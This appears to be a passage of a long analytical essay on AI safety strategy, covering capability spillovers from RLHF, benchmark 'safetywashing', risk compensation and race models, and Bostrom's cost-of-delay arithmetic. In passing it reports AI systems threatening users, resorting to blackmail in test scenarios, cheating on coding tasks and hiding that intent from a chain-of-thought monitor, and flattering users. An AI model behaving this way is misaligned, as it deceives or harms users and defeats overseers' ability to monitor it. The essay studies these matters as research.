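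Conjecture also argued that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so even a small push can have large consequences later. The size of those consequences depends on whether the push improves capabilities once or raises their growth rate. If capabilities double every year, a one-time improvement of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days. But if the push raises the growth rate by 1%, perhaps because a successful product pays for more research every year, a milestone ten years away arrives 36 days early. The effect of RLHF therefore depends heavily on how much investment it attracted.

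Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this in the comments on Christiano's post. Habryka thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that at least half of this effect was due to RLHF. Christiano put more weight on anyone being able to talk to ChatGPT directly, at a time when the public didn't know how good language models had become. After Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano said he could probably agree with the figure. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly toward general AI and to set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

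The closest thing to an experiment came that February, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users. Habryka took this as evidence against Christiano because he thought Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. This would be strong evidence if true, but his account of Sydney's training relied on another commenter's guesswork.

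It's also hard to tell from other laboratories what would have happened without the safety researchers. In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind described its own chatbot trained with RLHF, but it had helped invent the method. Later work suggests the basic idea was not hard to reach. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a way to train on human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason mainly through rewards for correct answers to math and coding problems. This reasoning training needed no human comparisons, although it used a variant of the algorithm OpenAI had used for RLHF.

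Christiano is probably right that someone would have trained chatbots with reinforcement learning anyway. That makes the spillover smaller but doesn't remove it because, as he acknowledges, the whole effect was to make this happen sooner. He also concedes that most of the more ambitious safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the necessary size by about a factor of 100. He could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

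### The "Safetywashing" study

RLHF is a single case, so we can't infer from it how closely safety and capability are connected in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection in benchmark scores. They gave each of 26 chatbots a capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighting the tests so that this single score captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

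A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that they are opposite. Higher safety scores always mean safer behavior.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
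| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

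For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

How researchers measure safety can matter as much as which safety topic they study. A model is well calibrated if it's right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

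Newer studies support the general finding but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that didn't work properly. Scores on the ethics and bias benchmarks were more closely related to capability than to one another. In one popular bias test, a model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there's no way to tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. But models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, so a developer can't fix both just by making a model smarter.

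*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which act on their own instead of only answering questions. Among about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, those with more academic knowledge were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior). The correlation with safe behavior weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when the sample grew from 7 models to 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also small, so the weaker correlations they found may not hold for today's systems.

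*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings, so even a benchmark unrelated to capability may be a poor measure of safety.

### What the correlations don't show

*Safetywashing* compares the benchmark scores of finished models, so it doesn't test whether safety research advances capabilities, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for that claim. Larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better on both TruthfulQA and mathematics, so the two scores rise together even if no safety researcher worked on any of the models. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with computing power alone.

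To measure a spillover, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one version of a model, leave an identical version alone, and compare their capabilities. They would also have to judge whether companies would have found the method anyway, and how soon. Even a perfect comparison would miss part of the effect. For example, RLHF helped AI companies largely by making existing abilities easier to use and sell, which a mathematics test barely detects. A low correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't rule out a spillover either, because an interpretability finding can inspire a better design without changing any model's safety score.

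The correlations are better evidence about the benefits of safety research than about its side effects. If models become more truthful as they get larger, research that makes today's models more truthful only achieves sooner what scaling would soon have achieved. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a companion post to the study, therefore advises researchers to focus on problems that scale doesn't solve.

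Safety seems to depend on more than scale. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, though they warn that their data can't show why.

### Three days a year

Without direct measurements, we can only make a rough estimate. Suppose safety is 8% of AI research, close to its share of papers at this year's conferences, and an hour of it contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as an hour of other research. Its contribution is then

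8% × 1/10 = 0.8%

of a year's progress, or about three days. Christiano has made a similar estimate, that safety researchers would speed up progress by less than 1% if they were a tenth of the field and ignored spillovers completely. The true effect could be smaller still, because additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers.

Whether three days matter depends on how much the research reduces risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1% of its current level, and that an extra year to prepare would lower it by 5%. Losing three days of preparation then raises the risk by about 0.04%, so the research lowers risk roughly 24 times as much as the lost time raises it. The research would do more harm than good only if each year of it brought dangerous AI forward by more than 73 days.

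The least certain input is the one-tenth rate, but even a much higher rate wouldn't reverse the result.

| Contribution to capabilities, compared with other AI research | Speed-up per year |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 3 days |
| Half | 15 days |
| The same | 29 days |

But the margin depends on how much the research lowers the risk. If a year of it lowers the risk by only 0.1%, the break-even point falls from 73 days to about 7, and research that contributes to capabilities at half the usual rate does net harm. People who think most early safety research is ineffective should therefore worry most about spillovers.

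An average can also understate the effect of one very productive idea. From 2019 to 2021, safety made up about 0.6% of conference papers. If that was its share of all research, the same formula predicts a total speed-up of about one day over the five years from the first RLHF paper to ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that his own contribution alone was a few days. If Habryka is right about ChatGPT, and RLHF deserves half the credit, the speed-up was four to eight weeks, or 25 to 50 times what the formula predicts.

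Suppose there's a one-in-ten chance each year that safety researchers find another idea that speeds up capabilities by six weeks. This raises the expected speed-up by about four days, to seven. That is still far below 73 days, but it equals the break-even point for someone who thinks a year of safety research removes only 0.1% of the risk. Safety research could also produce an unusually valuable idea for reducing risk, which the average would understate too.

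Automated research could raise the rate for ordinary work as well. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested this summer could work on any goal with a score, so a company could have them do capability research by replacing the sycophancy benchmark with a mathematics test. A safety team that builds better research agents might therefore contribute to capabilities at the full rate. It may still add little to the company's progress, because other teams have strong reasons to build such agents themselves and far more computing power. Safety used only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the July week for which the company published figures.

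### Which research to do, and what to publish

A spillover is a drawback of a particular project, so it matters more for choosing projects than for setting the total budget. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up safety while slowing down the more dangerous technologies.

A safety project can be worth doing even if it speeds up capabilities somewhat. In the example above, bringing dangerous AI forward by a week raises the risk by about 0.1%. A project that lowers the risk by 0.5% but brings dangerous AI forward by a week therefore still lowers it by about 0.4% overall, four times as much as a project that lowers it by 0.1% with no spillover. Researchers who refused to do anything commercially useful would have to give up most work on making models reliable or honest.

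Ren and colleagues prefer a stricter rule, under which safety research should pursue only goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities. Researchers can't easily estimate how many days a project will speed up capabilities by, and they have reasons to underestimate it. As Conjecture points out, investors, journals and the press all reward advances in capability, so people will find arguments for making them. The rule works reasonably well as a starting point, but it would have excluded RLHF whether or not the method turned out to be essential for safety. The rule is most convincing for projects whose safety benefit is vague, or whose results larger models will soon achieve anyway.

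Deciding whether to publish research is separate from deciding whether to do it. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Conjecture, a small group around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for several years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to reason this way, and the models' capabilities rose significantly. Keeping the technique quiet for longer might have slowed the companies down.

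But the same technique later gave safety researchers a way to see what models were planning. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a second model could read a reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When the company penalized the reasoning model for writing about cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Other developers needed to know this to avoid the same mistake, and publishing it did little to help them build stronger models.

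Secrecy also doesn't slow the company that made the discovery. If a laboratory finds a cheaper way to train obedient models and keeps it private, its own products still improve, while its competitors' models stay less safe than they could be. Withholding a method makes the most sense when an outside research group developed it and it would make models much more useful but only slightly safer. Tests for deception and reports of training that backfired are usually worth publishing, because other developers can't guard against failures they don't know about.

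## Do better safety methods lead developers to take more risk?

When a new safety method makes AI systems less dangerous, developers may respond by building more powerful systems or releasing them sooner, and so give up some of the safety they gained. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk because protection has made each risky act less dangerous. Unlike a capability spillover, it can happen even if the method doesn't make any system more capable. Safeguards can have the same effect, because a company may decide that a stronger model is fit to release if a filter catches most harmful requests.

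### What happened when cars became safer

In the 1960s the American government required cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that were harder to penetrate, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, found no benefit, and concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers who felt protected took more risks. Riskier driving doesn't explain all of the offset, because buyers would have wanted some safety devices even without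 the rules.

Peltzman was more certain that the benefit was missing than he was of the reason. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a December 1975 monograph, he said only that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later studies mostly contradict Peltzman. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* argued that his death rates didn't properly separate cars from motorcycles. After correcting this and removing some misleading proxies, it found, using his own model, that regulation had reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and found that cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of what Peltzman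 had found.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths by significantly less than the government had estimated, but found no significant support for risk compensation. A 2023 replication by Anderson and colleagues, which FORRT records as successful in an entry of the same title, linked the stricter kind of seat belt law to 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

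*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two studies of NASCAR races as especially strong evidence of a large risk compensation effect. Racing drivers may compensate more than commuters because going slightly faster can win them a race, while a commuter gains little by driving recklessly.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) reports that, according to Hedlund's 2000 research review, whether people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk depends on four things: whether they notice the measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have. AI companies know which safety methods they use, test how well they work, face strong competition and decide for themselves what to release. They therefore seem more likely than commuters to respond to better safety methods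 by taking more risk.

### A developer that weighs danger against profit

Suppose a developer chooses a level of capability, c, to maximize

b ln(c) − d·a·c

The first term is the benefit to the developer. The logarithm means that every doubling of capability is worth the same amount, and b sets how much. In the second term, a is the expected damage per unit of capability and d is the share of that damage that the developer bears. The developer stops when one more unit of capability brings in as much as it costs, so b/c = d·a, and

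c = b/(d·a)

Total expected damage is a·c, which equals b/d, so it does not depend on a, the danger per unit of capability. If research halves a, the developer doubles capability and the total damage stays the same.

In the table, b is $1 billion, each unit of capability initially causes $40 million of expected damage, and the developer bears a quarter of that damage. The last column is the change in the developer's benefit plus the reduction in total expected damage.

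| Change | Capability | Expected damage | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $4 billion | – |
| Research halves the danger | 200 | $4 billion | $0.69 billion |
| The developer bears half of the damage | 50 | $2 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Both | 100 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Research halves the danger, but capability can't exceed 120 | 120 | $2.4 billion | $1.78 billion |

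Research is still worth $690 million in this example, because the developer gets a more capable system for the same damage. If the developer had left capability at 100, the research would have been worth $2 billion, so risk compensation reduces its value by about two-thirds. That lowers the optimal research budget but doesn't make it zero. However, the research is worth nothing to someone who cares only about preventing the damage.

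Greater liability does reduce the damage, because the developer can't avoid the higher cost by adding capability. Better safety methods also reduce the damage if technology limits capability. With a limit of 120, the developer can offset only part of the safety gain by adding capability. With a limit of 80, it would already have been at the limit, so halving the danger would halve the damage.

The effects cancel exactly because the benefit is logarithmic in capability. If the benefit of an extra unit of capability is instead inversely proportional to the square of capability, halving the danger lowers total damage by 29%. If it is inversely proportional to the square root, total damage doubles. Nobody has measured which of these is closest for AI.

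The developer in this example also has only one choice, while real companies can spend on safety as well. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* predicts that advances in capability will increase how much a reasonable developer is willing to give up for safety. A company whose models are already very useful might therefore use some of its gain to make them safer.

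### When a catastrophe would cost the developer everything

*Notes on risk compensation* studies a harsher case in which a catastrophe also destroys whatever the developer had before. With capability C and safety work S, the probability of survival is e^(−C/S), and the developer maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k = 1, this gives:

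| Safety work | Survival, no limit on capability | Survival, capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

At first AI is so dangerous that the developer doesn't build it. Safety work then makes building it worth the risk to the developer, which lowers the chance of survival. The post compares this to airplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. But once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, since pilots had little to gain from being reckless.

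Compensation can therefore be more than complete only if developers are holding capability far below the level they would choose if safety were no concern. This means risk compensation gets worse as developers become more careful. A commenter on the post doubted that companies were showing any such restraint. Its author agreed that they mostly weren't, but thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits and posed large risks. The training pauses of 2026 suggest that it has begun to change.

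### Models of AI races

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and several co-authors have studied what competition adds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each start with some research capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety subtracts directly from performance, k, and the first state wins with probability

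e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states equally. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that performance has more effect on who wins. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by η, the loss a state suffers if its rival wins, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9 and the lead is 0.2, the leader accepts a 78% chance of disaster if it wins. If the two states are equally capable, neither invests in safety. When performance hardly affects who wins, both choose full safety.

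These results show why racing states cut corners, but the effect of better safety knowledge is addressed more directly in a 2022 working paper by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a breakthrough that every company can use may leave AI systems as risky as before, because companies use the whole gain to outperform one another. Total risk can rise, but only if the breakthrough works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

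The offset disappears when companies reach a level of performance that they can't afford to exceed. A large safety improvement may therefore reduce risk even when small ones don't, because only the large one brings companies to that limit. Reckless companies may already be at that limit, so in this model safety research helps most when companies care least about safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety is

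s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is computing spent on safety, p is performance, and θ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. Cheaper computing raises the risk of disaster if θ is large enough. The model also suggests what happens when research improves A, the productivity of safety work. Suppose two identical developers would lose only the prize in a disaster, and α is one half, a value the paper uses as an illustration. Solving for the point where neither wants to change its spending shows that a higher A leads both to buy more performance, but the risk of disaster still falls. The compensation is real but incomplete.

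*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a more worrying result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. Safety research that turned a high risk into a low one could therefore start a race.

All these models assume that developers weigh danger carefully, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose the unsafe option even when its maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and chose it more often when they were behind. If developers act like this, greater liability would reduce risk less than the simple model predicts. Safer methods would also lead to less extra risk-taking, because developers who take the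 risk anyway have little caution left to relax.

### Did safeguards make riskier releases possible?

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is probably the clearest case. The company couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, and its policy didn't allow it to release such a model without stronger protection. Earlier that year, its researchers had published a filter that reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters of this kind. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with similar precautions.

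In both cases, a safeguard allowed a company to release a model that its rules would otherwise have barred, which is how risk compensation starts. But the added risk probably offset only a small part of the safeguard's benefit. If the test results held in real use, a successful jailbreak of the new model would have to do almost 20 times as much harm as before to cancel the filter's benefit. The evidence is also anecdotal. Without the filter, Anthropic might have withheld the model, or it might have weakened its policy and released it anyway.

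### Partial fixes and false confidence

Developers can also overcompensate because they think a method works better than it does. Suppose the developer in the second table has done 2 units of safety work but believes it has done 4. It then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1 and expects a 47% chance of survival. The true chance is 22%, and it would have been 61% if the developer had judged its work correctly. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that misperception can also reduce risk compensation, for example when developers underestimate an improvement.

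*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from earlier technological disasters, gives a reason to expect overconfidence. Most AI safety work either aims to make individual components more reliable or consists of audits that nobody has shown to improve safety, but accidents depend on the whole system of people, organizations and incentives around a model.

The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) extends the argument with the example of a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and she falls further. Similarly, fixing an AI system's small failures could let developers keep making it more powerful until a large failure occurs.

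The argument doesn't require the late failure to be certain. If a late failure would do 100 times as much harm as an early one, preventing the early failure is a mistake whenever it leaves more than a 1% chance of the late one. But this assumes that the early failure would make developers stop or teach them something. If they would carry on regardless, preventing it has no such downside.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits the false-confidence argument well. The update passed automated tests and user trials with good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The July 2026 attack is a more serious example, since OpenAI presumably wouldn't have given its agents such a test unless it believed its containment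 would hold.

OpenAI also learned from both failures. After the first, it said it would test for sycophancy before releases, and after the second it introduced its costly new monitoring. We can't tell from two cases how often a partial fix makes things worse, particularly since failures are more likely to be reported than releases that go well.

### Can reckless developers overtake careful ones?

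Some advocates of regulation argue instead that when researchers invent a costly safety method, only careful companies adopt it voluntarily. The method slows those companies down, so investment and talent move to less careful rivals, which then use their better models to improve even faster.

Suppose a careful and a reckless company are equally likely to build the first very powerful system, with a 4% risk of catastrophe if the careful one wins and 10% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 7%. A new method halves the careful company's risk but slows it so much that its chance of winning drops to 20%. The overall risk is then

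20% × 2% + 80% × 10% = 8.4%

The method backfires if the careful company's chance of winning falls below 37.5%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A leader that slows down for safety could let it catch up. In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidizing a developer usually makes the world safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes the world more dangerous if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

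Methods that require smaller sacrifices from developers avoid the problem, because even reckless companies may adopt them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less by choosing them. However, these methods are the most exposed to ordinary risk compensation, since every competitor can use them to take more risk. Methods that require larger sacrifices, and that only some companies adopt, do less to increase risk-taking across the industry, so the two objections apply mainly to different research.

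There is some evidence of the pressure that the uneven-adoption argument describes. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and the model led several benchmarks. But the missing report doesn't prove that xAI did less testing, and the model would very likely have led those benchmarks even if xAI had written one. Careful companies can also lose business. In 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the American government designated the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to federal contractors.

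Less cautious developers haven't clearly overtaken more careful ones so far. Anthropic had the most safety staff of the four laboratories in Glass.ai's count, and it still builds some of the strongest models. Expensive safety methods can also spread without regulation after a failure, as OpenAI's monitoring did. But a company that has just suffered an embarrassing attack has unusually strong reasons to pay for monitoring, and rivals that avoided one might not follow.

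## What does delaying advanced AI cost?

Slowing AI down gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also postpones whatever good the technology will do. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, delaying it means more people will die of them. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

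In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view to see what follows from it. This view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but the generations who would never be born don't add to the loss. Bostrom warns that a full judgment about timing would have to include other considerations.

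### Now or never

The paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world is younger than about 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

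(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be one third. If life also became twice as good, the 60 years would count as 120, and the highest acceptable risk would be two thirds.

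These thresholds are very little help in deciding whether to launch today. Launching today can be better than never launching and still be much worse than launching in two years, after more safety work. Similarly, a heart patient who needs an operation might sensibly wait for a better surgeon.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, so each person has an 80% chance of surviving. Bostrom's appendix sets the yearly death rate before launch at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the world waits a year, 97.5% of people live to see the launch. They are better off for waiting if

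97.5% × (1 − new risk) > 80%

which requires a new risk below about 18%. A year's delay therefore pays for itself if it lowers the launch risk by about 2 percentage points. (This leaves out the value of the extra year itself, which is tiny next to 1,400 years.)

But a death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the real one. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion alive. At that rate, the delay needs to lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

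| Launch risk today | Cut needed to justify a year's delay, at a 2.5% death rate | Cut needed at the real rate of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than the whole risk | 0.75 points |
| 5% | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 80% | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |

The two rates differ because the world's population is young. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming a constant death rate and an average of 40 years of life remaining, so 22% of today's people die within a decade in his model. At the current rate of 0.75%, about 7% would, or slightly more because they would be getting older. The 0.75% figure is better for a delay of a few years, but over several decades the death rate among people alive today would rise well above that.

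The best delay in Bostrom's model depends heavily on the death rate. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his model is eight months. With the real death rate, his formula gives about 11 years, or a little less if we allow for aging.

Even at the real rate, people who think the risk is very low have little reason to wait. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate could justify a delay of about six months at most, and only if the delay removed the whole risk.

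The calculation also works for short delays like Anthropic's. About 7 million people die in six weeks. If postponing a training run by six weeks also postponed the end of disease by six weeks, the delay would have to lower a 20% launch risk by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. Other companies can continue in the meantime, so the effect on when cures arrive is probably much smaller.

### Why fast and slow progress both favor an early launch

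How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts below this level, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are some of the resulting delays, using his 2.5% death rate:

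| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The longest delays are in the middle of the table, where safety research makes moderate progress. When progress is rapid, a short wait removes most of the risk, and waiting longer means more deaths for very little additional safety. When there is almost no progress, the risk next year will be about the same as today's, so people die during the wait for almost no reduction in risk. For example, if an 80% risk falls by only 0.1% of its value each year, waiting a year lowers it by 0.08 percentage points, far less than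 the half a point needed to justify the deaths.

The second half of this reasoning is hard to accept, because it means society should still launch if researchers make no progress on an 80% risk. The conclusion follows from comparing 1,400 years with 40, and doesn't hold for every set of assumptions. With a 99% starting risk and no progress, never launching is better even in this version of the model.

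### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom therefore also discounts future years at 3% annually. An average of 1,400 more years is then worth only about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%. The exact figure of 1,400 also matters much less, since even a life expectancy of a billion years would raise the threshold only to about 45%.

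Better lives have the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the discounted threshold rises to 72%, and waiting does more harm because it delays the improvement. Discounting can then be a reason to hurry. But a better future also gives people more to lose if the launch fails. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, it's best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterward.

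Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he assumes that each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before. He takes the rate of this decline from studies of how people value longer lives. The table adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
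|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | None | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterward | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus caution | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The middle column ranges from no delay to 29 years, so the model's results are unreliable when safety progress is slow. The right-hand column varies much less.

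Even in the cautious version, society accepts very large risks. In the last row of the right-hand column, it waits 8.4 years and then launches AI with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, society launches when the risk is still 48%.

### The case for pausing late

Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly once developers have a working AGI, which is a reason to pause at that point, before releasing it widely. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by roughly half in the first 1.3 years.

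In one scenario AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after it becomes available depends on what the risk is today:

| Risk today | Best pause once AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5 years |

These results imply that continuing the pause during the fastest period is worthwhile if the risk is still above about 2.5%. The threshold rises to about 9% during the year of 25% progress, and to about 31% once progress slows to 5% a year. A short pause is therefore best when the risk is moderate and a few months of work on the finished system would remove much of it.

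Several of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. Even with different assumed timings, time would be most valuable when researchers can use it best, which is probably late in development.

If society can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, in many of the scenarios it is best to get there sooner and pause before release. With AGI five years away, a 20% risk and 10% safety progress a year until then, the best plan is to get AGI at once and release it 1.3 years later. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on somebody stopping when a finished system would be worth more than ever and rivals might be only months behind. A developer who hurries to AGI and then can't pause has given up years of safety work without getting the pause in exchange.

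An early pause can fail as well. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a more useful one later. Development might move to less careful countries or to military programs. If chips keep improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ends. Bostrom thinks these problems are less likely if a leading company voluntarily uses part of its lead to pause than if a government imposes a ban, but the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. A global ban could last longer, possibly forever, and would need powerful enforcement.

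### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studied the related choice of how many years society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people can accept much more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

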